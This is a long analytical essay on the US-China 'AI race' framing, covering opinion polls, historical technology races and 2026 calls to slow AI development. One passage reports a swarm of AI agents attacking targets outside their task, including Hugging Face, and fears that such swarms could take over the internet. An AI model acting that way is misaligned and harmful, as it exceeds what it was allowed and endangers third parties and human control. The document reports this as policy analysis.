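The strongest predictor of support for military AI, by far, was the belief that AI benefits society. On the seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 more support, and each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force, went with 0.17 more. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. In four European countries, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive, so the method could detect an effect of distrusting a rival.

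In both Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States more tended to be more supportive. Among Americans, this looks like the part of nationalist feeling that involves attachment to one's own country, without hostility to a rival. The effect is small, though. Moving from the lowest to the highest trust in one's own country adds about 0.4 points of support, compared with about 2.7 for moving from the lowest to the highest view of AI's benefits.

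People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more favourable to its military use, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. One explanation they offer is that someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and expects other states to build it anyway, may feel that their own army needs it. Another is that people who rate the risks highly simply think AI is important. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the first would explain the Brookings and Gallup answers.

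The result on China is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. Support for military AI is different from thinking of AI as a race, and a person could believe in an economic race while disliking autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues also compared people with the same level of hawkishness, so if distrust of China makes Americans more hawkish, the comparison would miss part of the effect of that distrust. Even then, China would be one reason among several for wanting a strong military.

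### Safety against staying ahead

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between safety rules and staying ahead. TIME published a June 2024 survey of 1,040 people by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for more caution. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports two surveys by the pollster Change Research, of 2,299 registered voters in 2025 and 2,702 in 2026.

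| Survey | The careful option | What it competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| AIPI, June 2024 | Using the American advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Building it as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% for caution |
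| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules at home | American companies becoming less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules, across party lines |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possibly ceding the lead in AI to China | Majority for stricter rules; more Republicans for than against |

AIPI's wording favours the result it wanted. The first cautious option is to keep weapons from foreign enemies, so a voter could choose it out of worry about China. The second combines safety with American control of everyone else's AI. About a quarter of the sample picked neither option, which suggests that many people did not see their own view in either. The 2026 Change Research question is fairer because it describes the drawback of regulation in the terms opponents use.

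*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which support for guardrails and copyright was more common than the belief that America must lead China in technology. The poll was conducted for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI companies to respect copyright, so its sponsor also had an interest in the result.

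Academic researchers without such a stake found the same preference. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, participants chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature influenced the choice. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. US respondents had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the effect was too weak to rule out chance.

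Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals did not mention a rival, but the answers may still show some national feeling. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, while Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The two countries said to be racing each other were the least attracted to international rules, as one would expect if people there were thinking about their country's position. But Americans did not reject international rules, and left-right ideology made no difference to people's choices.

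Party does matter when the question involves China. Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI, and they are warier of China. In a May 2026 survey by the conservative think tank American Compass, 78 percent of Democrats said that 25 years of free trade with China had been good for the United States, compared with 42 percent of Republicans. Swartz also finds Republicans more opposed to regulating AI. Yet in AIPI's 2024 survey, Republicans' and Democrats' answers matched to the percentage point. The gap may have grown after Donald Trump returned to office and adopted the race as his own cause, or AIPI's mention of terrorists and adversaries may have appealed especially to Republicans. Testing these explanations would require repeating the same question over several years, and Change Research altered its wording between 2025 and 2026.

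### Why people want both

These answers seem to contradict the polls on leadership. RAND found that large majorities rated American leadership in AI as important. In Pew Research Center's survey, 43 percent called it extremely or very important and another 34 percent somewhat important. Swartz shows the same apparent contradiction within one survey from March 2025, in which most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI, but most also wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive.

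The kind of question asked is part of the explanation. People can rate both leadership and safety as highly important, but a question that makes them choose shows which matters more to them when the two conflict. Many people see leadership as a real but secondary goal.

People may also doubt the conflict itself. The argument for speed assumes that rules slow the leader and that the United States is the leader. Many Americans already think China is ahead, so a warning about "ceding the lead" may seem to them to come too late. The belief is not new. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 53 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States rated American research that highly.

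Others would resolve the conflict by binding both countries. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which tested arguments for AI safety, conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men objected that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, which is also the argument lobbyists use against safety bills. But most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They accepted the race framing but concluded that both sides should stop, which is not what its sponsors usually want.

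No poll in the table specified how much AI development would slow or what would happen if China got ahead. Some of those who choose safety might change their minds if it meant a two-year delay and Chinese weapons that American forces could not stop. The Brookings and Gallup answers suggest that they would, at least for weapons. Public opinion probably depends on whether people think of a competition over chatbots or over missiles, and "AI race" could mean either.

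### Whether leaders follow the public

Public feeling allows politicians to talk about a race with China but doesn't seem to require it. Only 22 percent of Americans told Pew that leading in AI was not too important or not at all important, so a senator who names China as the rival has little to fear from voters. But most voters also say they want AI safety rules, and several of the most prominent politicians who talk of a race, including Trump and Senator Ted Cruz, cite China as a reason to avoid such rules. Voters' feelings cannot explain that choice, and the politicians' own beliefs or the interests of companies and donors are more likely reasons for it.

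Politicians can probably ignore the majority for the reason Friedman gives, which is that few people besides the affected companies will notice how they vote on a safety bill. Leaders might also misread their voters, as Kertzer and colleagues found foreign-policy professionals do. Researchers could check this by asking members of Congress to guess how voters answered the Change Research question.

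Elite opinion may matter more than public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg classed participants as elite if they had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, and this group favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Pew found that half of Americans with a bachelor's degree thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI, compared with 39 percent of those without one. Officials, executives and journalists mostly come from these groups. Their concern for national rank could be sincere but unrepresentative, and a lobbyist in Washington would find them a more receptive audience than the public.

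Those who favor the national-feeling explanation can point out that the American experiments are few, the main one is eight years old, and none tests the effect of years of repetition. The Chinese studies also show that reminders of rivalry can sway people when they feel their country is under attack. An incident that Americans blamed on Chinese AI might have a similar effect, and the polls on safety would then be a poor guide to how voters would react.

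Without such an incident, the framing probably depends more on what leaders say than on how ordinary Americans feel about China. A further decline in hostility to China would then do little to end the framing, because most voters are not demanding it now. A change in what leaders say could have a quick effect, particularly on Republicans. If Republicans' stronger attachment to the race framing comes from Trump, it should weaken when he or his successor stops talking about the race. If it comes from an older distrust of China, it should hardly change.

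## How earlier technology-race framings ended

People still describe AI development as a race, so nobody can yet say how long that framing will outlast the conditions that produced it. Americans have described other technologies as races against a named rival, and some of those races are over. In the 1950s and 1960s they competed with the Soviet Union over missiles and the Moon. In the 1980s they feared that Japan would be first to build thinking computers, and that race is the closest parallel to AI today.

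### The missile gap

By the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. An ICBM could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other, and no defence could stop it. If the Soviets had several hundred and the Americans a few dozen, a surprise attack might destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet government announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November a committee appointed by President Eisenhower finished a secret report on the danger, which the press was soon discussing.

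Officials had already been through a similar scare about bombers. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali says the Soviets flew the same bombers past foreign observers several times at a 1955 air show. The journalist Fred Kaplan adds that American analysts, relying partly on that show, predicted 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not build that many. Many analysts still assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to strike first, so they concluded that it was building missiles instead and kept the forecast at 500.

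The military services made their own estimates, and the Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, made the highest. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that in 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. The CIA forecast about 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Kaplan says the Soviets turned out to have four.

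The Air Force wanted a bigger budget, which probably explains why its estimate was the highest, but not the whole error. Even the Army and Navy, which had no reason to help the Air Force, were wrong by a factor of about twelve. This was partly because of Soviet secrecy and partly because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, exaggerated. He said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted as fact his claim that mass production had begun. A weak rival can therefore help to spread a race framing by pretending to be strong.

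The analysts also compared the number of missiles the Soviets *could* build with the number the Americans *planned* to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviets would probably do.

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap as a simple charge against the Republican administration in his 1958 Senate campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association notes that he chose the Air Force's figures over those he received from Eisenhower's officials. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed him on Soviet missiles in 1960. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, suggests comparing Kennedy's national security speeches before and after that briefing, which would be a good test of whether he was responding to evidence. Many voters were already worried. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration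 and the First Minuteman Deployment* describes widespread fear for national security by the end of the 1950s, though it gives a general account of the mood, not a measurement.

Better evidence ended the dispute over the missile gap. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Between June and September 1961, American analysts sharply cut their estimates of Soviet ICBMs. The United States had deployed its first ICBM in 1959 and had never had fewer than the Soviets. In a taped conversation with Kennedy, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the myth of the gap on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", and Kennedy joked that he had helped to spread it.

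The spending outlasted the claim of a missile gap. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two additions to the defence budget that together raised it by more than 15 percent. The historian Christopher Preble argues that the administration kept the myth alive to justify this build-up, according to the publisher's description of his book on AbeBooks. But the Arms Control Association says the official claim began to fade as early as a press briefing in February 1961. Both accounts could be partly right if officials privately doubted the gap but were in no hurry to correct the public. The Berlin crisis that year gave Kennedy another reason to spend. The revised estimates helped officials plan weapons purchases for 1962 and 1963, but the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs by the late 1960s.

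Over the next three decades, Americans also kept trying to close new gaps with the Soviet Union, and often learned much later that Moscow had been the one struggling to catch up. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that several emerging missile states could deploy ICBMs within five years. The commission again focused on what rivals could do, but those rivals were now much smaller countries.

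### The race to the Moon

Unlike the missile gap, the Moon race had a finish line that everyone could recognise, and the rivalry was less of an illusion. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and it secretly built a giant rocket for a lunar landing, which failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972.

Kennedy chose the Moon in large part because of how the project would look. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) recounts that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a programme to desalinate seawater, which could have improved health around the world. Kennedy told him that he was a great scientist but a lousy politician. At Rice University in 1962, the president said that no nation that expected to lead others could stay behind in the race for space. His taped private remark to the head of NASA shows that he cared mostly about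 beating the Soviets.

Most Americans were less enthusiastic about spaceflight than this history suggests. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) uses polling data to challenge the common belief that NASA enjoyed outstanding public support in the 1960s. *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*, an article that draws on Launius's work, reports that support for continuing human exploration of the Moon passed 50 percent only once during the Apollo programme, in October 1965. People often ranked spaceflight near the top of the programmes they would cut.

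Americans were slow to decide that the Moon landing had been worth the cost. In a 1970 Harris poll 39 percent thought so, and in a 1979 NBC/AP survey 41 percent did, according to the television station KEYT. The figure reached 64 percent around the fiftieth anniversary, long after the spending had ended.

The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, points out that these pollsters asked irregularly and kept changing their wording. Wording matters a great deal. In 2003, support for sending astronauts back to the Moon was 22 points lower when the question mentioned spending billions of dollars. The questions also don't measure support for the race framing itself. A person could want to beat the Soviets and still think the price too high, just as many Americans today want their country to lead in AI and also want stricter rules.

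Even so, the polls make it hard to argue that the public forced Kennedy into the race. Leaders who worried about national standing started it, and Congress paid for it, though much of the public would have preferred to save the money. Kennedy was not fully committed to the race framing. In September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together.

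After Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in July 1969, the race was no longer a reason to hurry. NASA's share of federal spending had already fallen from its peak of over 4 percent in 1966, and by 1975 it was about 1 percent. The last crew left the Moon in 1972, and in 1975 American and Soviet astronauts docked their spacecraft in orbit. NASA survived, but it had to find other reasons for sending people into space, such as the promise that a reusable shuttle would make flights cheap and routine. Roland and Shiman judge that Apollo succeeded in the contest for prestige but disappointed as the first step in human space exploration that officials had promised.

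A race framing can end quickly when someone wins, even if the organisation that benefited from it still needs money. The AI framing is less likely to end this way, because most versions of the AI race have no agreed finish.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference in Tokyo to present a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. These were meant to store knowledge, draw conclusions from it and understand human language, whereas earlier machines processed data. The institute set up to build them borrowed about 40 young researchers from Japanese computer companies for three years each. The researchers planned to use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and to run it on machines with many processors working at once.

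The best-known American warning came from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They thought the United States was two to three years ahead, but wrote that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". *The great race*, an August 1983 review in the Christian Science Monitor, summarises the options they gave the country, which were to muddle through, form industrial consortia, join the Japanese, concentrate on software, or create a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They strongly preferred the laboratory.

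Feigenbaum had a good deal to gain. He was a leader in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by following large numbers of rules, and he had co-founded two companies that sold them, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had long funded his work. When he testified to Congress about the Japanese threat, he recommended DARPA as one of the agencies that could respond, and both companies later won contracts under the programme DARPA created. But he also knew the Japanese project unusually well and may have been impressed by it. His interests also matched his long-held belief in expert systems.

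John McCarthy, another AI pioneer at Stanford, was skeptical in a 1983 review for the magazine *Reason*, which survives as a draft in SAILDART (1983), an archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's files. He expected the Japanese to succeed in building parallel machines but doubted that they could make them intelligent on schedule, because common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could plan. When he visited the institute and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was.

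McCarthy also attributed the project's fame to stagnating Western economies, Japan's lead in cars, and journalists' fatigue with the energy crisis. He said computer scientists then used Japan to spur on their colleagues and governments, in language implying that "only one computer industry can survive, theirs or ours". He opposed a crash programme like Apollo, whose managers had known at the start what they needed to build, and wanted the government to fund proposals from individual researchers instead. That would have suited researchers like him, so he was not a neutral judge either. His forecast turned out to be much more accurate than Feigenbaum's.

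Governments and companies had already begun to respond. William Norris, chairman of the computer company Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders together in early 1982, and they formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. It opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. In 1984 Congress cut by two-thirds the antitrust damages that such ventures could face. Japanese competition had thus proved useful in arguing for looser antitrust rules, and technology companies later used Chinese competition to argue against antitrust bills. Britain started its Alvey programme for computing research in 1983, and the European Community followed with ESPRIT in 1984. Europeans were worried about American companies as well as Japanese ones.

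### How far DARPA sold its programme on Japan

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 pursuing machine intelligence. The programme is the best-documented case of officials choosing a rival to suit an audience, because Roland and Shiman interviewed the people who ran it and read their drafts.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more money for research he thought was ready to produce results. He proposed this to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plans. Cooper concluded that the Japanese project was no great threat to the United States but a powerful argument for funding. He and Kahn were among the Americans who went to Japan to look at the project, and they came home believing the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong approach.

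The official reasons for the programme changed with each draft. In September 1982 Kahn cited competition with Japan to justify the level of spending and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main outside threat, and the plan was now to give the armed forces a computerised assistant for pilots, a battle-management system and an unmanned underwater vehicle. The research Kahn wanted was much the same in both drafts.

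Cooper and his colleagues then adapted their case to each audience, offering the armed services new weapons and researchers new money. In Congress, the most persuasive argument was competition from Japan. Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper in April 1983 that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese, who he feared would do to computers what they had done to cars. He recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument.

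Nothing as candid as Cooper's account has come out about AI and China. He was describing his own tactics years afterwards, when he had little reason to make them look worse than they were. His admission strongly supports the explanation from interests, but also shows its limits. Cooper had not caused Battista's worry about Japan, which began before he asked for the money. Some of the programme's supporters shared that worry. Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computing laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that on learning of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". DARPA's managers needed an audience that already believed in the threat, and American losses in cars and electronics had created one.

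The fear of Japanese computers faded for several reasons. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a New York Times report from June 1992, when the Japanese project was ending after ten years and about $400 million. The project had missed many of its goals, the industry had moved in another direction, and the American lead in AI and software had grown. The government offered to give the software away, even to foreigners. The project's defenders could say that it had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

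American officials had also begun to find the argument less useful before the Japanese project failed. In January 1990, officials planning a new programme in high-performance computing agreed to justify it by the country's need for faster machines and networks, not by economic competitiveness. The technology and many of the people were the same, but the White House had changed. President George H. W. Bush's advisers disliked industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, and talk of competitiveness would have sounded too much like it.

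Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 without achieving machine intelligence. DARPA had quietly redirected its effort towards very fast computers, and according to Roland and Shiman only the accountants noticed the end. The agency had kept spending under the old budget heading after the original goal lapsed, a mild form of institutional lock-in that preserved the funding better than the idea of a race with Japan.

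### Comparing the cases

| | Missile gap | Moon race | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | The Air Force, Kennedy and other Democrats | Kennedy and NASA | Feigenbaum and DARPA's managers |
| Possible gain | Missile budgets and votes | National standing and NASA's budget | Research money and contracts |
| Public feeling | Fear for national security | Support for the cost rarely above half | Little evidence on the public; alarm in Congress |
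| Rival's threat | A working missile, but very few of them | An early lead, then a rocket that failed | Strong in electronics, weak in AI |
| What ended the framing | Satellites and a spy | The American landing | The project's failure, and officials turning to other arguments |
| What lasted longer | A larger missile force and later "gaps" | NASA, with a smaller budget | Funding for high-performance computing |

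The three cases partly fit several of the predictions made earlier for AI. When the Soviet force turned out to be tiny, officials dropped the claim within about a year, as the real-competition explanation would suggest, but they kept the missiles. DARPA's managers changed rivals between drafts and dropped the competitiveness argument when it stopped helping, as the interests explanation predicts. The role of national feeling is hardest to see. It mattered to leaders in the Moon race and to members of Congress worried about Japan, but there is no good evidence in either case that ordinary voters demanded a race.

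Across all three cases, the named rival changed, but people kept describing technology in much the same way, as a race against a foreign country. The Soviet Union gave way to Japan in the early 1980s, returned in the 1983 draft, and was later replaced by China. In 2023 Bill Nelson, then the head of NASA, said that the United States was in a space race with China. The habit therefore seems to last much longer than any single version of it. A sceptic could answer that there was no habit, and that Americans were reacting each time to whichever country was actually closest. Japan really was winning markets in the 1980s, as China is now.

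Japan is also a partial test of whether Americans must distrust a country before they name it as a rival. It was a democracy and a military ally, and members of Congress feared it anyway. The test is only partial because many Americans resented Japanese success in manufacturing, and old images of a threatening Asia may have made that resentment stronger.

In 1963 Kennedy backed an American supersonic airliner, partly because Britain and France were building Concorde. Congress stopped funding it in 1971, though the Europeans and the Soviets went on to fly theirs. Roland and Shiman say the plane's supporters could not present it as economical or harmless to the environment. Competing with allies may have been a weaker reason to keep spending than competing with an enemy, but the project's cost and noise could explain its cancellation equally well.

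That failure exposes a problem with the three main cases. All are famous American examples in which the race framing helped to win a great deal of money, and all are over, so they cannot show whether such framings usually end. The cases are also not independent, since Sputnik helped to start both the missile gap and the Moon race. A better sample would include race framings that failed to attract money and ones from other countries, such as Britain's and Japan's own accounts of their computing programmes.

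The AI race also differs from these cases in ways that could make its framing last longer. The missile gap lasted about four years and the Moon race about eight, while Americans have been talking about an AI race with China for at least nine. Satellites could count missiles, but they can't show how capable an AI model is, and evaluations that put Chinese models behind have not ended talk of a race in Washington. The earlier projects depended on government money, so officials could weaken them by cutting their budgets. AI companies have investors and customers, so they can keep paying to promote a race after Congress has lost interest.

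## Whether the framing survived the slowdown calls and summits of 2026

Most of the prominent speakers were still using the race framing ten weeks after the first calls for a slowdown in September 2026, though some were using it for a new purpose. The heads of several leading AI companies had said that the industry should slow down, and later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Either change might have weakened the framing, because an executive who wants a slower pace has less use for the argument that every month counts, and a president who negotiates with China about safety has some reason to stop describing it as an opponent.

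### Slowing by the size of the lead

The calls for restraint began among employees of AI companies, who published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which made progress much faster. And over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

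He proposed three steps, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

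Amodei's plan still treated the rivalry with China as a limit on how far to slow. As Bauschard (2026) summarizes it in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expected those projects to run the risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and thought that even if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*), and to do so he backed measures against distillation and restrictions on sending chips and chip-making equipment to China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

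At the start of the essay, Amodei uses the word "race" for competition among companies, which can make them more careless or more careful. His argument about China doesn't use the word, but it still describes a race, in which one country must stay ahead of a named rival or face domination. David Sacks had treated a lead of six to nine months as a reason to hurry, whereas Amodei treats it as time that American companies can spend on safety.

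Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. The table shows how long Chinese companies would also have to be delayed for American companies to slow down without falling behind, which is the length of the slowdown minus the American lead. The three leads used are ChinaTalk's estimate, the nine months that Ahmed thought possible, and 18 months, the middle of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic hoped in May democracies could secure.

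| American lead now | American delay of 6 months | American delay of 12 months | American delay of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | None | 5.5 months | 17.5 months |
| 9 months | None | 3 months | 15 months |
| 18 months | None | None | 6 months |

If ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead over Chinese companies is right, Amodei cannot have even one extra year unless those companies slow down too. This explains why he wants both tighter export controls and a slower pace. The two requests are compatible if the lead is what makes a delay possible, though *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, calls the combination an unresolved tension. To Beijing, a plan that depends on holding Chinese companies back looks much like any other attempt to do so.

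In the table, the Chinese delay is something Washington would have to impose or negotiate. ChinaTalk argues that much of it would happen automatically, because Chinese companies benefit greatly from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and read about promising techniques. ChinaTalk estimates that without a leader to follow, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If following closely saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies held back each new model for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

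These estimates are rough, and a delay in releasing models is not the same as slower research, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. But if they are roughly right, Amodei's limit is too strict, and the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with Beijing. That should reassure anyone who talks about a race only because China is close behind.

Bauschard, who writes about teaching and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he fairly objects that Amodei skips a crucial step by never explaining how a better model leads to military domination, since drones also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This is less convincing, because Amodei treats these as separate possibilities and thinks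 both would be dangerous. Bauschard adds that a huge American lead might push Chinese leaders to act against Taiwan or American AI companies before it was too late.

The other executives said less about China. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Neither mentions China in the replies quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Altman's omission is noticeable because OpenAI had mentioned China in every policy proposal it sent the government in 2025, but his post was only a few sentences long. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had used the rivalry in the usual way, in an essay of 10 August that Rendall and colleagues quote in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

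In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He welcomed the new hotline with China and wanted more coordination on safety, while "holding the line on export controls". He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and two months of diplomacy had not obviously changed his view of China.

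### China as a reason not to slow

Republican leaders answered the first essay within days. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) takes his remarks from a Reuters report. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium. The China argument is much stronger against a moratorium than against a modest delay, because under Amodei's own rule a complete stop of a year would use up the American lead.

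Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his boast about leading China also date from that week, so he was at least partly replying to the slowdown call. But The New Indian Express reports that he also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. China was one reason among several, and he might well have opposed the plan even if Chinese AI had been years behind. Some commentators took up the slogan with more enthusiasm. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised Trump's instincts about technology.

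Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was closer to Amodei than either of the others. He said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create, but that the country had to stay ahead of China because "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Amodei cited Bessent by name when he described the danger of a Chinese lead. As in the dispute over chips, people who wanted different policies started from the same premise.

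The premise may make a slowdown harder to arrange even if both countries would like one. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, have modelled the situation as a game between a leader and a laggard. According to the New Indian Express, the result depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of AI would be, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints.

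Amodei seems to fear the last of these. The column points out that in the model a laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it runs short of chips. Sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would therefore help more than export controls, but Amodei gave that idea one sentence and chips three paragraphs. The column also says that remarks like Bessent's put the winner's gain at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. Bessent could reply that a winner really would gain that much. The model can't be used to settle that, because the researchers have to choose the size of the prize before they can calculate anything.

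### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in May, in September and on 19 November, when Xi chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. On 25 September their governments announced an AI dialogue and the incident channel. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials had still not settled the details of the incident channel when the leaders met in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports.

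The most specific result in November concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind". Bessent apparently saw no conflict between cooperating with China on weapons and continuing to race it, even though he thought it was far behind in chips.

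During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also went on competing over missiles after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The New Indian Express notes that the treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its computers are training a more powerful model or answering users' questions. Washington and Beijing are therefore more likely to agree on incidents and weapons than on the pace of development, which is what people usually mean by a race.

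Trump spoke differently in Shenzhen than he had at home. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes much of his speech. He said that the United States was "proud to be the world leader" in superintelligence, warned of some "bad elements" in the technology, and promised to resist "any form of globalist regulation". The quoted passages are full of national pride but name no rival, so by a strict definition they are not race framing. But he was speaking as Xi's guest, and in September he had named China in messages to an American audience. Bessent also named China on American television the day after the speech.

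Xi rejected the idea of a contest. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and later in Shenzhen he asked Trump to strengthen coordination so that AI would stay under human control. His policies are more competitive than his language. He has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, with a shared cloud platform, which would give developing countries an alternative to Western systems. If they accept it, Chinese technology will gain users that American companies also want.

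### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Chinese state media treated the whole American debate as a disagreement about tactics. Every expert in Qi's article in Global Times, a state newspaper, took this view. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American officials wanted to preserve their country's dominance, and that company leaders talked of slowing down to stop Chinese competitors from catching up. He doubted that any of them would actually slow down. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, blamed Americans' habit of expecting other countries to treat them as they would treat others.

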